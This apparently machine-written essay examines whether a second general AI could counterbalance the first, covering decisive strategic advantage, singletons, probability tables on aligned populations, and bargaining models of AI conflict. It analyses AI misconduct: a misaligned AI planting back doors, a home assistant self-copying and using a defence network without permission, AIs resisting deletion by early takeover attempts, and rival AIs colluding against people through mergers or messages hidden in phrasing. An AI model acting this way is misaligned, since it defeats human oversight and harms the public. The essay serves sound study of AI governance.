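# Whether a rival AI could keep the first general AI in check

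## What a counterweight AI is and what it would have to do

A counterweight AI is a second general AI that someone builds, or keeps strong, to stop the first from dominating. A general AI, or AGI, can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the early 2000s over whether power in a world with such systems would end up in one place or in several, and whether people could influence the outcome. Building a counterweight is one proposed way to do that.

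The proposal assumes that one company or government has a working general AI and nobody else does. The owner can run many copies of it, put them to work on AI research, and use what they find to build a better system, which then does the next round of research. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and if it goes far enough it ends in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Meanwhile, everyone else is trying to catch up. The time between the first general AI and the second is the lag, and much of the argument depends on how much the owner, or the AI itself, could do during it.

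### What domination would mean

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single AI project could come to dictate the future. The book's central term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, offers something closer to a test, under which an agent has the advantage when it has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. By that test, a counterweight could be much weaker than the leader as long as it keeps one move the leader cannot counter, just as a country with a few well-hidden nuclear missiles can deter a country with thousands.

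An owner with such an advantage could use it to set up a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. His examples include a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. The advantage does not have to lead to a singleton. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on what nuclear-armed states might do as AI upsets the balance between them, includes a story in which the winning government gives up its power and lets all people share roughly equally in shaping the future. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, that Bostrom thought a superintelligence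 less likely than a group of humans to hold back in this way.

A unipolar outcome is a future in which one AI, or one group commanding it, holds power that no one can resist. In a multipolar outcome, several AIs or their owners hold power and none can overrule the rest. Whether an outcome is multipolar can depend on whether one counts AIs or their owners. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences in *The Polarity Problem*, while *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts nations. In one of the latter's multipolar stories, the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence in one datacentre complex that all of them can inspect, so the world is multipolar but has no counterweight AI. Conversely, thousands of AIs could work inside a singleton, since Bostrom allows a singleton to contain any number of independent agents with their own goals.

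Researchers disagree about whether a lead would turn into domination. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to general AI, assumes that whoever comes second gets approximately nothing, because the first system will speed up progress in everything from automated research to weapons. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's post, thought a jump large enough for domination was conceivable but unlikely. New technologies usually spread, and a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. If Christiano is right, rivals will appear without anyone planning them, but if second place is worth nothing, a rival that arrives second will be useless. A deliberate counterweight makes most sense somewhere between these positions, where a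 lead is dangerous but takes a while to become final.

### Three versions of the proposal

One version keeps a rival close behind the leader from the start. To keep the lag short, a government might pay for a second laboratory or stop the leader from buying its nearest competitor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink in any case as more groups try to build general AI. The drawback is that the race then continues the whole time people are still learning how to make these systems safe.

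In another version, nobody sets out to build the rival until a general AI exists, and they then do so presumably in a crash programme. This avoids years of racing, but the builders have the first AI's whole lead to make up. The quickest way to do that is to steal the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop a state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. A competitor with enough skill to use and improve the stolen model could therefore catch up by copying, but the copy would also have any flaws the original had.

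The remaining version relies on a large population of AIs that restrain one another, rather than on a single rival. The writer David Brin proposed a form of it in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. His AIs would be separate and roughly equal in strength, each would have an identity anchored in a particular piece of hardware, and those that reported a misbehaving peer would be rewarded. Some populations would be much more stable than others. In what Takahashi calls the multipolar scenario, one agent could still break away and dominate unless treaties or the resistance of the others prevented it. In the "ecosystem" scenario, the AIs hit a limit before any of them can dominate, so no counterweight is needed. But they also become so entangled with each other and with human life that nobody can switch the network off to correct a mistake.

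A large population of general AIs may not stay large, either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay about the danger of obedient AIs in too many hands, considers a loose coalition of AIs and the people who direct them that would watch everyone else to stop further general AIs from appearing, which would again leave only a small group.

### What the rival is meant to check

An aligned AI has goals that fit what people want from it, and a misaligned AI does not. The awkward question is which people. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formula that makes the question exact. The AI chooses actions so as to raise the sum

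Σ c(d) · u(d)

where u(d) is the value that person d puts on an outcome, c(d) is the weight that the AI gives to that person, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights the AI serves everybody. With weights in proportion to shareholdings it serves a company's owners. If one person has a weight of 1, it serves that person alone, and an engineer who inspected it would find nothing broken.

A counterweight might therefore face a misaligned AI, an obedient AI that a company owns, or an obedient AI that a state owns. A counterweight that works well against one of these can be useless against another.

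If a misaligned AI plants a back door in the software it writes for its owner, the owner is a victim like everyone else and will give an auditor all the logs. A second AI from another developer could then read the code and find the back door, even if it were somewhat weaker than the AI it was checking. But if the first AI planted the back door because the chief executive asked for it, the auditor gets no logs and has no authority to act on its suspicions.

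An ordinary commercial competitor may do more good against the company. Hospitals, banks and ministries that depend on one firm's AI have to accept its terms, but they can leave if there is a second supplier. States also act as a check on companies. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano thought it more likely that someone would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with stealing the world's assets. But a competitor that trains its AI by the same methods may offer little protection against misalignment.

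If a state owns the first AI, a competing company inside its borders is probably no help, because the state can take over that company too. The rival has to be out of the state's reach, which in practice means another powerful state must own it. Such a rival might deter the first state from conquering other countries, but it would do much less to protect the first state's own citizens. Hibbard warns that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of soldiers, and a foreign AI that only defends its own country would not prevent that.

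### Who prefers one AI and who prefers many

Brin and the writer Ramez Naam both want many AIs. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) relies on competition between equals, like that between lawyers or scientists. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) points to the last century's record of concentrated power.

Bostrom is harder to place, having argued in the 2005 essay that some problems may have no solution without a singleton, but not that a singleton would be good. These problems are arms races, a scramble for space that uses up its resources, extreme inequality after one group's breakthrough, and evolutionary pressures that push life towards terrible outcomes. Bostrom also pointed out that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants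 or show its people a better example, but under a singleton there are no other states to do this. Supporters of a counterweight want to keep roughly these protections. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

Hibbard called the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". Nobody can predict how many such systems would interact, or be confident that they would help people rather than harm them. But whoever controls a single system has absolute power over humanity and every temptation to abuse it. Choosing one might not even be possible, since corporations and nations that cannot agree on a shared system may each build their own. Hibbard also thought the political risks of AI were greater than the technical ones. He expected a small group to use AI against everyone else sooner than he expected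 AI to turn on humanity, which would make the obedient AIs in the examples above the more urgent cases.

### Five conditions and a price

To work, a counterweight must arrive in time, be strong enough, not share the first system's faults, be willing to oppose that system, and leave people safe in the process.

Whether a counterweight arrives in time depends partly on growth rates. If both systems double in ability every month, a follower three months behind always has one-eighth of the leader's ability. If the doublings come faster as the systems improve, the leader's relative advantage grows, so a project that starts just behind can be far inferior by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. In Grace's summary, the historical leads Bostrom cites range from a few months to a few years. The evidence on this condition comes from models that compare the lag with the time an attack or a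 defence would take, and from the record of how closely AI companies have followed one another.

How strong the rival must be depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Where defence is easy, a much weaker rival is enough. Takahashi suggests that the leader's edge may matter less than it seems, because many problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. A leader would then need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be sure of outwitting them. But Takahashi also allows that luck could give one agent a brief, nearly decisive edge, which it then makes permanent before the others recover. Computer security is the obvious place to look for evidence, because attackers and defenders there already use AI.

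Independence is easier to overlook. Suppose that each of two systems has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If their faults are unrelated, both go wrong 9% of the time. If they share the fault, because their makers used the same methods or because one is a stolen copy, both go wrong 30% of the time and the second system adds no protection. A commenter on the draft of *The Polarity Problem* thought it unlikely that exactly one of ten AIs would be friendly, which suggests that such systems may mostly succeed or fail together. Experiments can show how much the errors of models from different developers overlap.

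A rival may also be able to oppose the leader but prefer to bargain with it. The same reader raised the possibility that AIs could make agreements they literally cannot break, in which case several of them would behave like one. The closest evidence on how the owners would behave is the history of balancing, in which states build up strength or form alliances against the strongest party. Experiments that put several AI systems together are more relevant to how the AIs themselves would behave.

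Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who generally favour multipolar outcomes, concede that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of conflict between AIs. The danger begins before the rival is finished, because a party that expects its opponent to be stronger later has a reason to launch a preventive attack now. According to *Against racing to AGI*, states that fear subservience are likely to consider both sabotage and military strikes. The owner of the first AI has a similar motive, since a counterweight is designed to become stronger. The evidence comes mainly from the history of states, and it is uncertain how much an AI would behave like one.

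It is hard for one rival to meet all five requirements. A stolen copy of the first AI could be available quickly and would start with the original's strength, but it would be the least independent kind of rival. A hostile state's own AI would probably be willing to oppose the leader, but it is also the rival most likely to lead to a war.

Competing to build a rival AI could also make developers less careful. Hibbard expected that corporations or nations close to superintelligence might cut corners on the ethics of their designs in order to have a system at all. Suppose again that two hurried developers each run a 30% risk of misalignment, with unrelated faults, and that one careful developer working alone could reduce the risk to 10%. If a sound AI always contains a faulty one, the race ends badly 9% of the time, which is hardly better than the careful developer alone. If a sound AI can't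 contain a faulty one, the race ends badly 51% of the time. These figures are invented, and race models treat the trade-off more carefully, but in this example a sound AI would have to contain a faulty one almost always for the race to be as safe as the careful developer alone.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* offers estimates that seem to favour several powers over one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at one in four for an attempt at a unipolar outcome and three in four for an attempt at a multipolar one. These are one person's guesses, and the essay's multipolar route relies mostly on inspections, treaties and shared projects, not on a race to build a second AI. If such arrangements could restrain the first AI on their own, a rival would be unnecessary.

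## Arguments that several general AIs are safer than one

Inspections and treaties only work if inspectors understand what they are inspecting, and they may not once an AI is much cleverer than they are. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, David Brin starts from this worry and advises anyone who fears such an AI to give it equally smart rivals with their own reasons to keep any one AI from taking over. Other arguments for having several AIs appeal to probability, trial and error, or political history.

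### Rivals as watchers

To hold someone to account, people have to notice what that person did and understand it soon enough to respond. Brin expects that people couldn't do either with a fast enough AI, and that only other AIs could keep up. Those AIs would also need a motive to look, which competition can provide. A lawyer checks the other side's contract for traps because a client has paid for it, and a car maker takes a competitor's car apart because finding a defect would help its own sales. The client and the car buyer both benefit, although neither could have found the problem alone.

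Having AIs watch one another has two advantages over rules that people write. Nobody has to list the forbidden behaviour in advance, and the watchers improve along with the AIs they watch, so the method might still work after human regulators can no longer follow what the AIs are doing.

Much of Brin's WIRED article is about identity, because nobody can reward or punish a program that copies itself freely. He proposes that each powerful AI keep one part of itself, which he calls a Soul Kernel, in its own piece of hardware, while the rest of the program could run anywhere. The kernel would serve as identification, like a driver's licence. A customer or another AI could query it to check whom they were dealing with, and refuse to do business if they got no answer. Weaker AIs would need a stronger one to vouch for them. Brin doesn't trust a registration number by itself, since a clever AI could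 forge one. An AI that reported a peer would get more memory or processing power as a reward.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to identify the AI responsible for an act. In its hypothetical example, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the AIs no longer exist and nobody claims the AI that approved the connection. Punishing a different AI won't deter the one responsible.

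As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property and make contracts, but only with a digital certificate unique to that company. The AIs running it would need its assets to pursue their goals, so they would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Over time, each company would behave like one agent, with property that a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues also expect companies that profit from trade to act together against one that turns against the legal order.

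This seems a sensible way to govern AIs that would be worse off outside the law. It is less convincing for an AI close to a decisive strategic advantage. Such an AI could lose its company and bank account and still gain overall, because winning would give it control of everyone else's companies and money.

Brin's comparison with lawyers also has a gap. Lawyers restrain each other in front of a judge who understands the case and whose orders both sides obey. If people are too slow to follow what the AIs are doing, it is unclear who the judge would be. In a later essay, *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brin grants that some entity has to make the rules, because any competitive system quickly falls apart without them. He also suspects that AIs would find it easy to split into separate units but much harder to keep those units sincerely competing.

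People could still judge some disputes between AIs, because confirming a fault is often much easier than finding it. If one AI reports that another has hidden a radio transmitter in a chip design, engineers can open the chip and look. But if it reports that the other AI's economic advice will leave the country dependent on that AI in ten years, people can't check the claim by inspection, and the accused AI will have a plausible answer. Rivals would help most in exposing faults that people can confirm, so a cautious AI with bad intentions would presumably stick to harms that are hard to verify.

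Brin also wants the AIs to be roughly equal, which he admits is difficult to arrange. A world with one general AI and no close rival is far from equal. In a January 2026 essay on worlds with many AIs, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that several weaker AIs could together make up the difference. In multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player with an early lead would normally keep pulling ahead, but the others can anticipate this and form an alliance, since the leader can beat any one of them but not all of them. This is a reason to want several followers rather than a single rival, but they help only if they arrive before the leader has won.

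### The 10% thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for having several AIs without assuming that any of them would watch the others. They suppose that each new general AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, then by the law of large numbers about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people will have some powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome, and add that people might keep some influence as a small partner in a coalition even if most of the AIs were misaligned.

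Having even a few AIs can make it more likely that at least one is aligned. If five AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But if all five share the same faults, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 10%. If they succeed or fail together half of the time and independently the other half, the chance is 25%. Experiments on how similarly models fail are needed to estimate where real systems would fall in this range.

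Developers could make the AIs' faults less similar by building them in different ways, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a single alignment method might then not work on all of them. If the variety cut each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5%, five independent AIs would have a 23% chance of including an aligned one. That is still better than the 10% chance with five copies of one design, but well below the 41% chance if each independent AI kept its 10% chance.

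So far the calculation only asks whether any aligned AI exists. One friendly AI among a hundred hostile ones may not do people much good. With n AIs, each independently aligned with probability p, the chance that at least k of them are aligned is

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i AIs out of n. The table gives the chance that people are safe, depending on how many of the AIs have to be aligned.

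| Aligned AIs needed | One AI at 10% | Ten AIs at 10% each | A hundred AIs at 10% each | One AI at 90% | Ten AIs at 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| A twentieth | 10% | 65% | 98% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| A tenth | 10% | 65% | 55% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 10% | 0.2% | almost 0 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| All | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 90% | 35% |

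If it is enough for a tenth of the AIs to be aligned, a population of AIs is much safer than a single one, though less safe than the thought experiment suggests. The aligned share will be close to a tenth but may fall slightly below it, so the chance of reaching a full tenth drops towards 50% as the population grows. The chance of having enough aligned AIs approaches certainty only if people can manage with clearly less than a tenth, such as a twentieth.

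If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned and people need half of the AIs on their side, a single AI becomes the better choice. It has a one in ten chance of being safe, while a large population of independent AIs would almost surely fail because the aligned share would be close to 10%. Larger numbers help when the odds are good. If each AI has a 60% chance of being aligned and a majority is enough, 101 independent AIs are safe about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for one.

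The bottom row describes a world in which one misaligned AI can ruin everything. If each AI is 90% likely to be aligned and their faults are independent, going from one AI to ten lowers the chance of safety from 90% to 35%. For ten to be as safe as one, each would have to be about 99% likely to be aligned. Shared faults would help in this case, because ten AIs that succeed or fail together are safe 90% of the time, like a single AI.

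The table also treats all AIs as equally strong. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", where the extra constraints on an aligned AI make it slightly less capable than a misaligned one. If a tenth of the AIs were aligned, they might then hold less than a tenth of the power. If one AI held more power than all the rest combined, the outcome would again depend on whether that one was aligned, however many others there were.

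### How many aligned AIs would be enough

In the thought experiment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but don't give a number. Other writers' estimates of how large it must be span almost the whole possible range.

In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a 2025 post on the blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger suggested that people might be safe even if no AI is aligned, because superintelligences could deter one another as nuclear powers do. An AI that tries to dominate has to expect the others to destroy it. Each might therefore stay "dark", using too few resources to attract attention, like the civilisations that hide from one another in the *Three-Body Problem* novels. Wenger was arguing against a crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In his account, mutual nuclear deterrence arose only because spies passed the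 secrets of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which then became a second nuclear power.

The two comparisons don't fit together well. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows roughly what the other has and can't destroy all of it in a first strike. Civilisations in the novels hide because a first strike does destroy its target, so whoever discovers a neighbour has a reason to strike first. An AI that conceals its strength can't use it to deter anyone. In both cases, only those who can hide or retaliate are protected, and people facing superintelligences might be able to do neither. Wenger accepts that the AIs could act together against humanity.

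Millidge's answer depends on the balance between offence and defence. Human societies survive despite having many criminals and sociopaths because the rest of the population can contain them. If defence is at least as easy as attack, a large enough majority of aligned AIs could contain a rogue AI in the same way and eventually shut it down. But if attack is much easier, a single rogue might be able to take over.

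Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects even powerful good AIs to fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust the good AIs enough. Trust would be a problem even with excellent technology, because a defending AI might need access to every major computer network to find an intruder, and people who can't tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one would be reckless to grant it. Byrnes thinks the feasible solutions may all be extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building general AI, building a defence system on a massive scale, or relying on friendly AIs that people can no longer correct, which would give up much of the control that a rival AI was supposed to preserve.

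Better defences would reduce the number of aligned AIs that people need. But Millidge points out that defences which stop a misaligned AI from harming people also stop an aligned AI from getting rid of its misaligned competitors, so people have to go on living with the misaligned AIs.

The proportion of aligned AIs may also change. Millidge worries that AIs which spend part of their effort on people will lose ground to AIs which spend everything on growth. If nine-tenths of the AIs by strength are aligned at the start, but the misaligned ones grow 10% faster in each round of expansion, the aligned AIs are no longer the majority after 24 rounds. Aligned AIs might also drift away from human values as they learn from one another, since most random changes of opinion would be for the worse. On the other hand, Brin cites the economist Robin Hanson for the idea that AIs may gain more allies if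 others don't find their values repulsive. Millidge had already discussed how human values might survive among many competing AIs in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Even if rivals keep the first AI in check for a few years, the AI population could slowly stop caring about people.

### Learning from failed attempts

Millidge's main argument for several AIs is that they would give people more than one try. If one AI could take control of everything, its designers would have to get its goals right the first time. If no AI could, people could study what went wrong with the first and build a better second, and the failed one would soon be obsolete anyway. Almost no difficult problem has ever been solved at the first attempt without feedback. Millidge gives the example of alignment research in 2015, when hardly anyone foresaw later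 language models. Researchers asked then to align GPT-4, without having seen it or its predecessors, wouldn't have known where to begin, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well.

Learning from failed attempts works only if people survive the failures, notice them, and can still change the next design. An invented example shows how much depends on survival. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and learning raises this to 20%, 30% and 40% for the next three. If every failure is survivable, the chance that at least one of the four attempts succeeds is 70%. If each failure has a 20% chance of being unsurvivable, the figure drops to 49%, and if that chance is 50%, it drops to 27%. Even 27% is better than the 10% chance from a single attempt, but only if one success is permanent and no later misaligned AI can undo it.

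Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Adler's review of the book describes their fear that aligning a superintelligence is a "one-strike-and-you're-out" problem. When an early aeroplane crashed, the pilot might die, but other engineers could learn from the wreck, whereas a failed superintelligence would leave no engineers alive to learn from it. On this view, the work on aligning GPT-4 is poor evidence, because GPT-4 couldn't have killed its developers however badly they had aligned it.

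Competition between several AIs might lead a misaligned one to show itself earlier, while people could still stop it. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its owners to delete it might attempt a takeover with little chance of success, since it would otherwise be certain to lose. It might also act early because it overestimates its strength or wants something much smaller than control of the world. The same essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model which knows it will be replaced within months may have to act at the first opportunity. Competition shortens the time before replacement, so misaligned AIs might act while they are still weak. However, developers would probably respond by training away the visible misbehaviour, and they couldn't easily tell whether they had removed the misaligned goal or only the tendency to act on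 it too soon.

A single developer can also make repeated attempts if its early systems are too weak to take over, and it may be freer than competing developers to stop for a year after a bad result. Rivals become useful once a failed system is strong enough to prevent its own replacement, because another developer's AI would be outside its control. But if developers hide their accidents from competitors, they might learn less from each failure than a single developer would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that more projects make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such AIs, and harder to detect and disable the dangerous ones. They conclude that although more projects make a multipolar outcome more likely, they may not make people safer on balance.

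### The record of plural societies

Ramez Naam argues from political history rather than predictions about superintelligence. He says plural societies have lasted and have done the most for their people's welfare and freedom, while concentrated power lay behind some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He expects accidents and malicious use in a world with many AIs, as with the printing press and the internet, but expects the benefits to outweigh them. Because the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, he argues, anyone who wants to treat AI as an exception to this history needs very strong evidence. Until someone provides it, he thinks people should prefer a world with many AIs.

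Naam (2026) thinks, in the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, that several companies that keep their models private are already a much smaller risk than one laboratory, and that models anyone can download reduce the danger of monopoly further. Wide access also lets ordinary organisations use AI to secure their own systems. Naam would like the whole field to use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs", which resembles Brin's scheme without the special hardware.

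One difficulty is that the record comes from a period in which no technology could have killed everyone. If one had, nobody would be left to count it, so the record is good partly because only survivors can consult it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that as we understand the world better, we keep producing technologies with more power to improve it and to damage it. If so, the printing press is weak evidence about superintelligence. Rod Deyo made the point more bluntly in a reader's reply to Naam's first essay, imagining a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

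The history may be the wrong comparison for several general AIs, because plural societies have many companies, parties and newspapers but also one state, whose police and courts can overrule all of them. A democratic world republic would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and it could be as plural as any society Naam admires. The record is good evidence against dictatorship, and so against letting one company or ruler command the only general AI. It is much weaker evidence that people would be safe among several superintelligences with no authority above them. Relations between states are a closer precedent for that.

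Naam told his interviewers that he would change his mind about preferring many AIs if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That is close to the bottom row of the table, where a single misaligned AI is enough to ruin everything. Naam regards such an AI as hypothetical, while Byrnes is trying to work out how anyone would defend against it. They could agree about the dangers of dictatorship and still disagree about this. Evidence about how well AI-assisted defence holds up against AI-assisted attack would do more to settle the disagreement than further examples from political history.

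## Arguments that rival AIs would fight or make deals at human expense

A misaligned AI could still be useful to people if it wanted to stop another AI from taking over, but the two might instead agree to divide what they both want, or their fight might ruin the world for everyone else. The hope that one would stop the other matters most when nobody knows whether either is aligned, because two systems with different bad goals would have a reason to oppose each other.

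### Why two AIs might prefer a deal

War is wasteful, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome they expect from fighting. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, who also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*, applies the model to a conflict between AIs and humanity, but the same reasoning applies to two AIs.

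Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same resources, worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the winner with the other 80. Each AI has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from war and prefers any split that gives it more. They could agree on 50 each, or on 58 and 42. In general, if the first AI wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the first expects p(1 − d) of the prize and the second expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect 1 − d from war, so keeping the peace gives them an extra d to share.

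These sums include no share for people. The 100 might consist of land, power stations and computer chips that people own now, and a split of 50 each would leave them with nothing. If the AIs took 45 each and left 10 for people, both would still do better than in a war, but they would do even better by dividing the 10 between themselves. The sums also leave out any harm to people. If the war destroyed farmland that neither AI had a use for, both would still put the war's losses at 20.

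A balance of power among AIs is different from a balance between AIs and people. In a multipolar outcome, people can lose control of their future as completely as they would to a single AI, if the AIs hold nearly all the power and none of them uses it on people's behalf.

### Why AIs might find it easy to agree

Human enemies often fail to make peace because neither trusts the other to keep its word. AIs may be able to avoid this problem by merging. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they must haggle, enforce contracts and miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but a bigger company has more trouble getting its staff to act in its interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

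Two AIs could merge by building a new one to pursue a combination of their goals. If U₁ and U₂ measure how much each of them values an outcome, the new AI would try to raise

w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U₂

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects the first AI's bargaining strength. This is Hibbard's formula for an AI that serves many people, except that the only two members of the public are AIs. Once they have handed over their resources, neither has to trust the other's promises, because there is only one agent left.

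In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai used this possibility against a proposal by Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees with few skills to offer can still live well where the locals respect property rights, and Hanson hoped the robots would keep the peace with people through the same laws they used among themselves. Dai answered that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The same objection applies to the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, which also depend on AIs needing courts and contracts to deal with one another.

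Dai's post also implies that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the combined system would have to be either correctable or not. The correctable AI, which people have most reason to trust, would be shut out of such mergers. This would keep it from joining a conspiracy, but it might also have to face a larger opponent alone, which would make it a weaker counterweight.

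Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that AIs might be able to ally against people even if they can't merge. In an illustrative story, two rival colonial powers reach a tribe's land, and the tribe offers to help one trap the other in return for protection. The tribe's envoys meet each power only occasionally, while the powers' diplomats talk constantly and understand each other's hints. The diplomats use the tribe's offer as leverage in their own negotiations until both powers know about it. The second power then makes a better counter-offer than the tribe could have thought of, and the two powers cheat the tribe together. They still hate each other, but they can negotiate far faster with each other than either can with the tribe.

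People who tried to play two superintelligences off against each other might be in the tribe's position. They could forbid the AIs to talk privately, but Ruthenis points out that AIs could hide messages in slightly odd phrasing or programming style. People could reward a third AI for exposing such messages, but the first one it decoded might persuade it to join the plot. Ruthenis also describes a theory that very capable AIs would reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choices and cooperate without communicating, but doesn't think the case for an alliance depends on it.

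These arguments are strongest for AIs well beyond human ability, but a rival has to keep the first general AI in check before AIs reach that level. To merge, two AIs must build a successor that reliably pursues the goals they agreed on, so they must solve the alignment problem their own makers failed to solve. They may not be able to state their goals precisely if those goals are spread through a neural network along with everything else it has learned. An early general AI might reasonably refuse to hand all its resources to a successor it didn't understand.

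An ordinary treaty could also be hard to enforce. A government can find and punish a person who breaks an agreement, but an AI that promised to delete its copies could hide some on computers its partner doesn't know about. Fast communication doesn't solve this problem, because either AI can still lie.

### Hidden strength and broken promises

Goldstein gives two main reasons why war can break out even when a deal would be better for everybody. One is that the sides may disagree about who would win. In the example above, where fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, suppose each AI believes it has a 65% chance of victory. Each then expects 52 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. A deal becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

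AIs could easily be that wrong about each other. According to Goldstein, nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, there are no past wars of this kind to learn from, and both sides can gain by bluffing. Goldstein is discussing conflict between AIs and humanity, but the same points apply to conflict between two AIs. But two AIs might judge each other better than people would judge either of them, because they could simulate thousands of battles and would perhaps interpret the results in similar ways. An AI could settle more doubts by letting the other inspect its code, but this would also reveal where to attack.

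Goldstein's other reason is that a promise may stop being worth keeping. Suppose the two AIs are equal today, both know that the second will have a 90% chance of winning in a year, and both care only about who ends up with the resources. The first expects 40 from a war now. If it waits, the second will expect 72 from a war and accept nothing less, so the first can get at most 28. The second could promise now to take only 55, but in a year it would gain by breaking its word. So the first does best to attack now, even though neither AI has misjudged anything.

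A rival that is catching up with the first general AI is in much the same position as the second AI here. The gap matters less if both expect to stay level afterwards. Sudden jumps in ability are worse than steady growth, and Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often adjust their bargains to a gradual shift. A deal can itself cause a shift. If two AIs divide the world's computer chips, the one with more chips can run more copies of itself and do more research, and may soon be strong enough to demand the rest.

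It is difficult to prevent deals between AIs without making war between them more likely. Goldstein suggests giving AIs very different designs, which would make it harder for them to act together against people, and tying each one firmly to a particular country. But AIs that think very differently are more likely to misjudge each other, and AIs with strong national loyalties might be more willing to fight their countries' wars.

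### Whether people could tip the balance

If two AIs are evenly matched, even a weak third party might decide which of them wins, so people could offer to help whichever AI treated them better. Suppose each AI has 48% of the world's power, people have the remaining 4%, and any group with more than half can impose its will. No party can win alone, but any two can win together, including people and either AI, who would have 52%.

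The Shapley value, from game theory, measures how much each party contributes to winning. If parties join a group one at a time, the credit goes to the one whose arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it gets the credit. If two AIs each have a strength of 48 and people have a strength of 4, any two of the three can win together but none can win alone, so the second to join always gets the credit. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a value of one third, even though each AI is twelve times as strong as people.

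| Strength of first AI | Strength of second AI | Strength of people | Value of first AI | Value of second AI | Value of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 52 | 44 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

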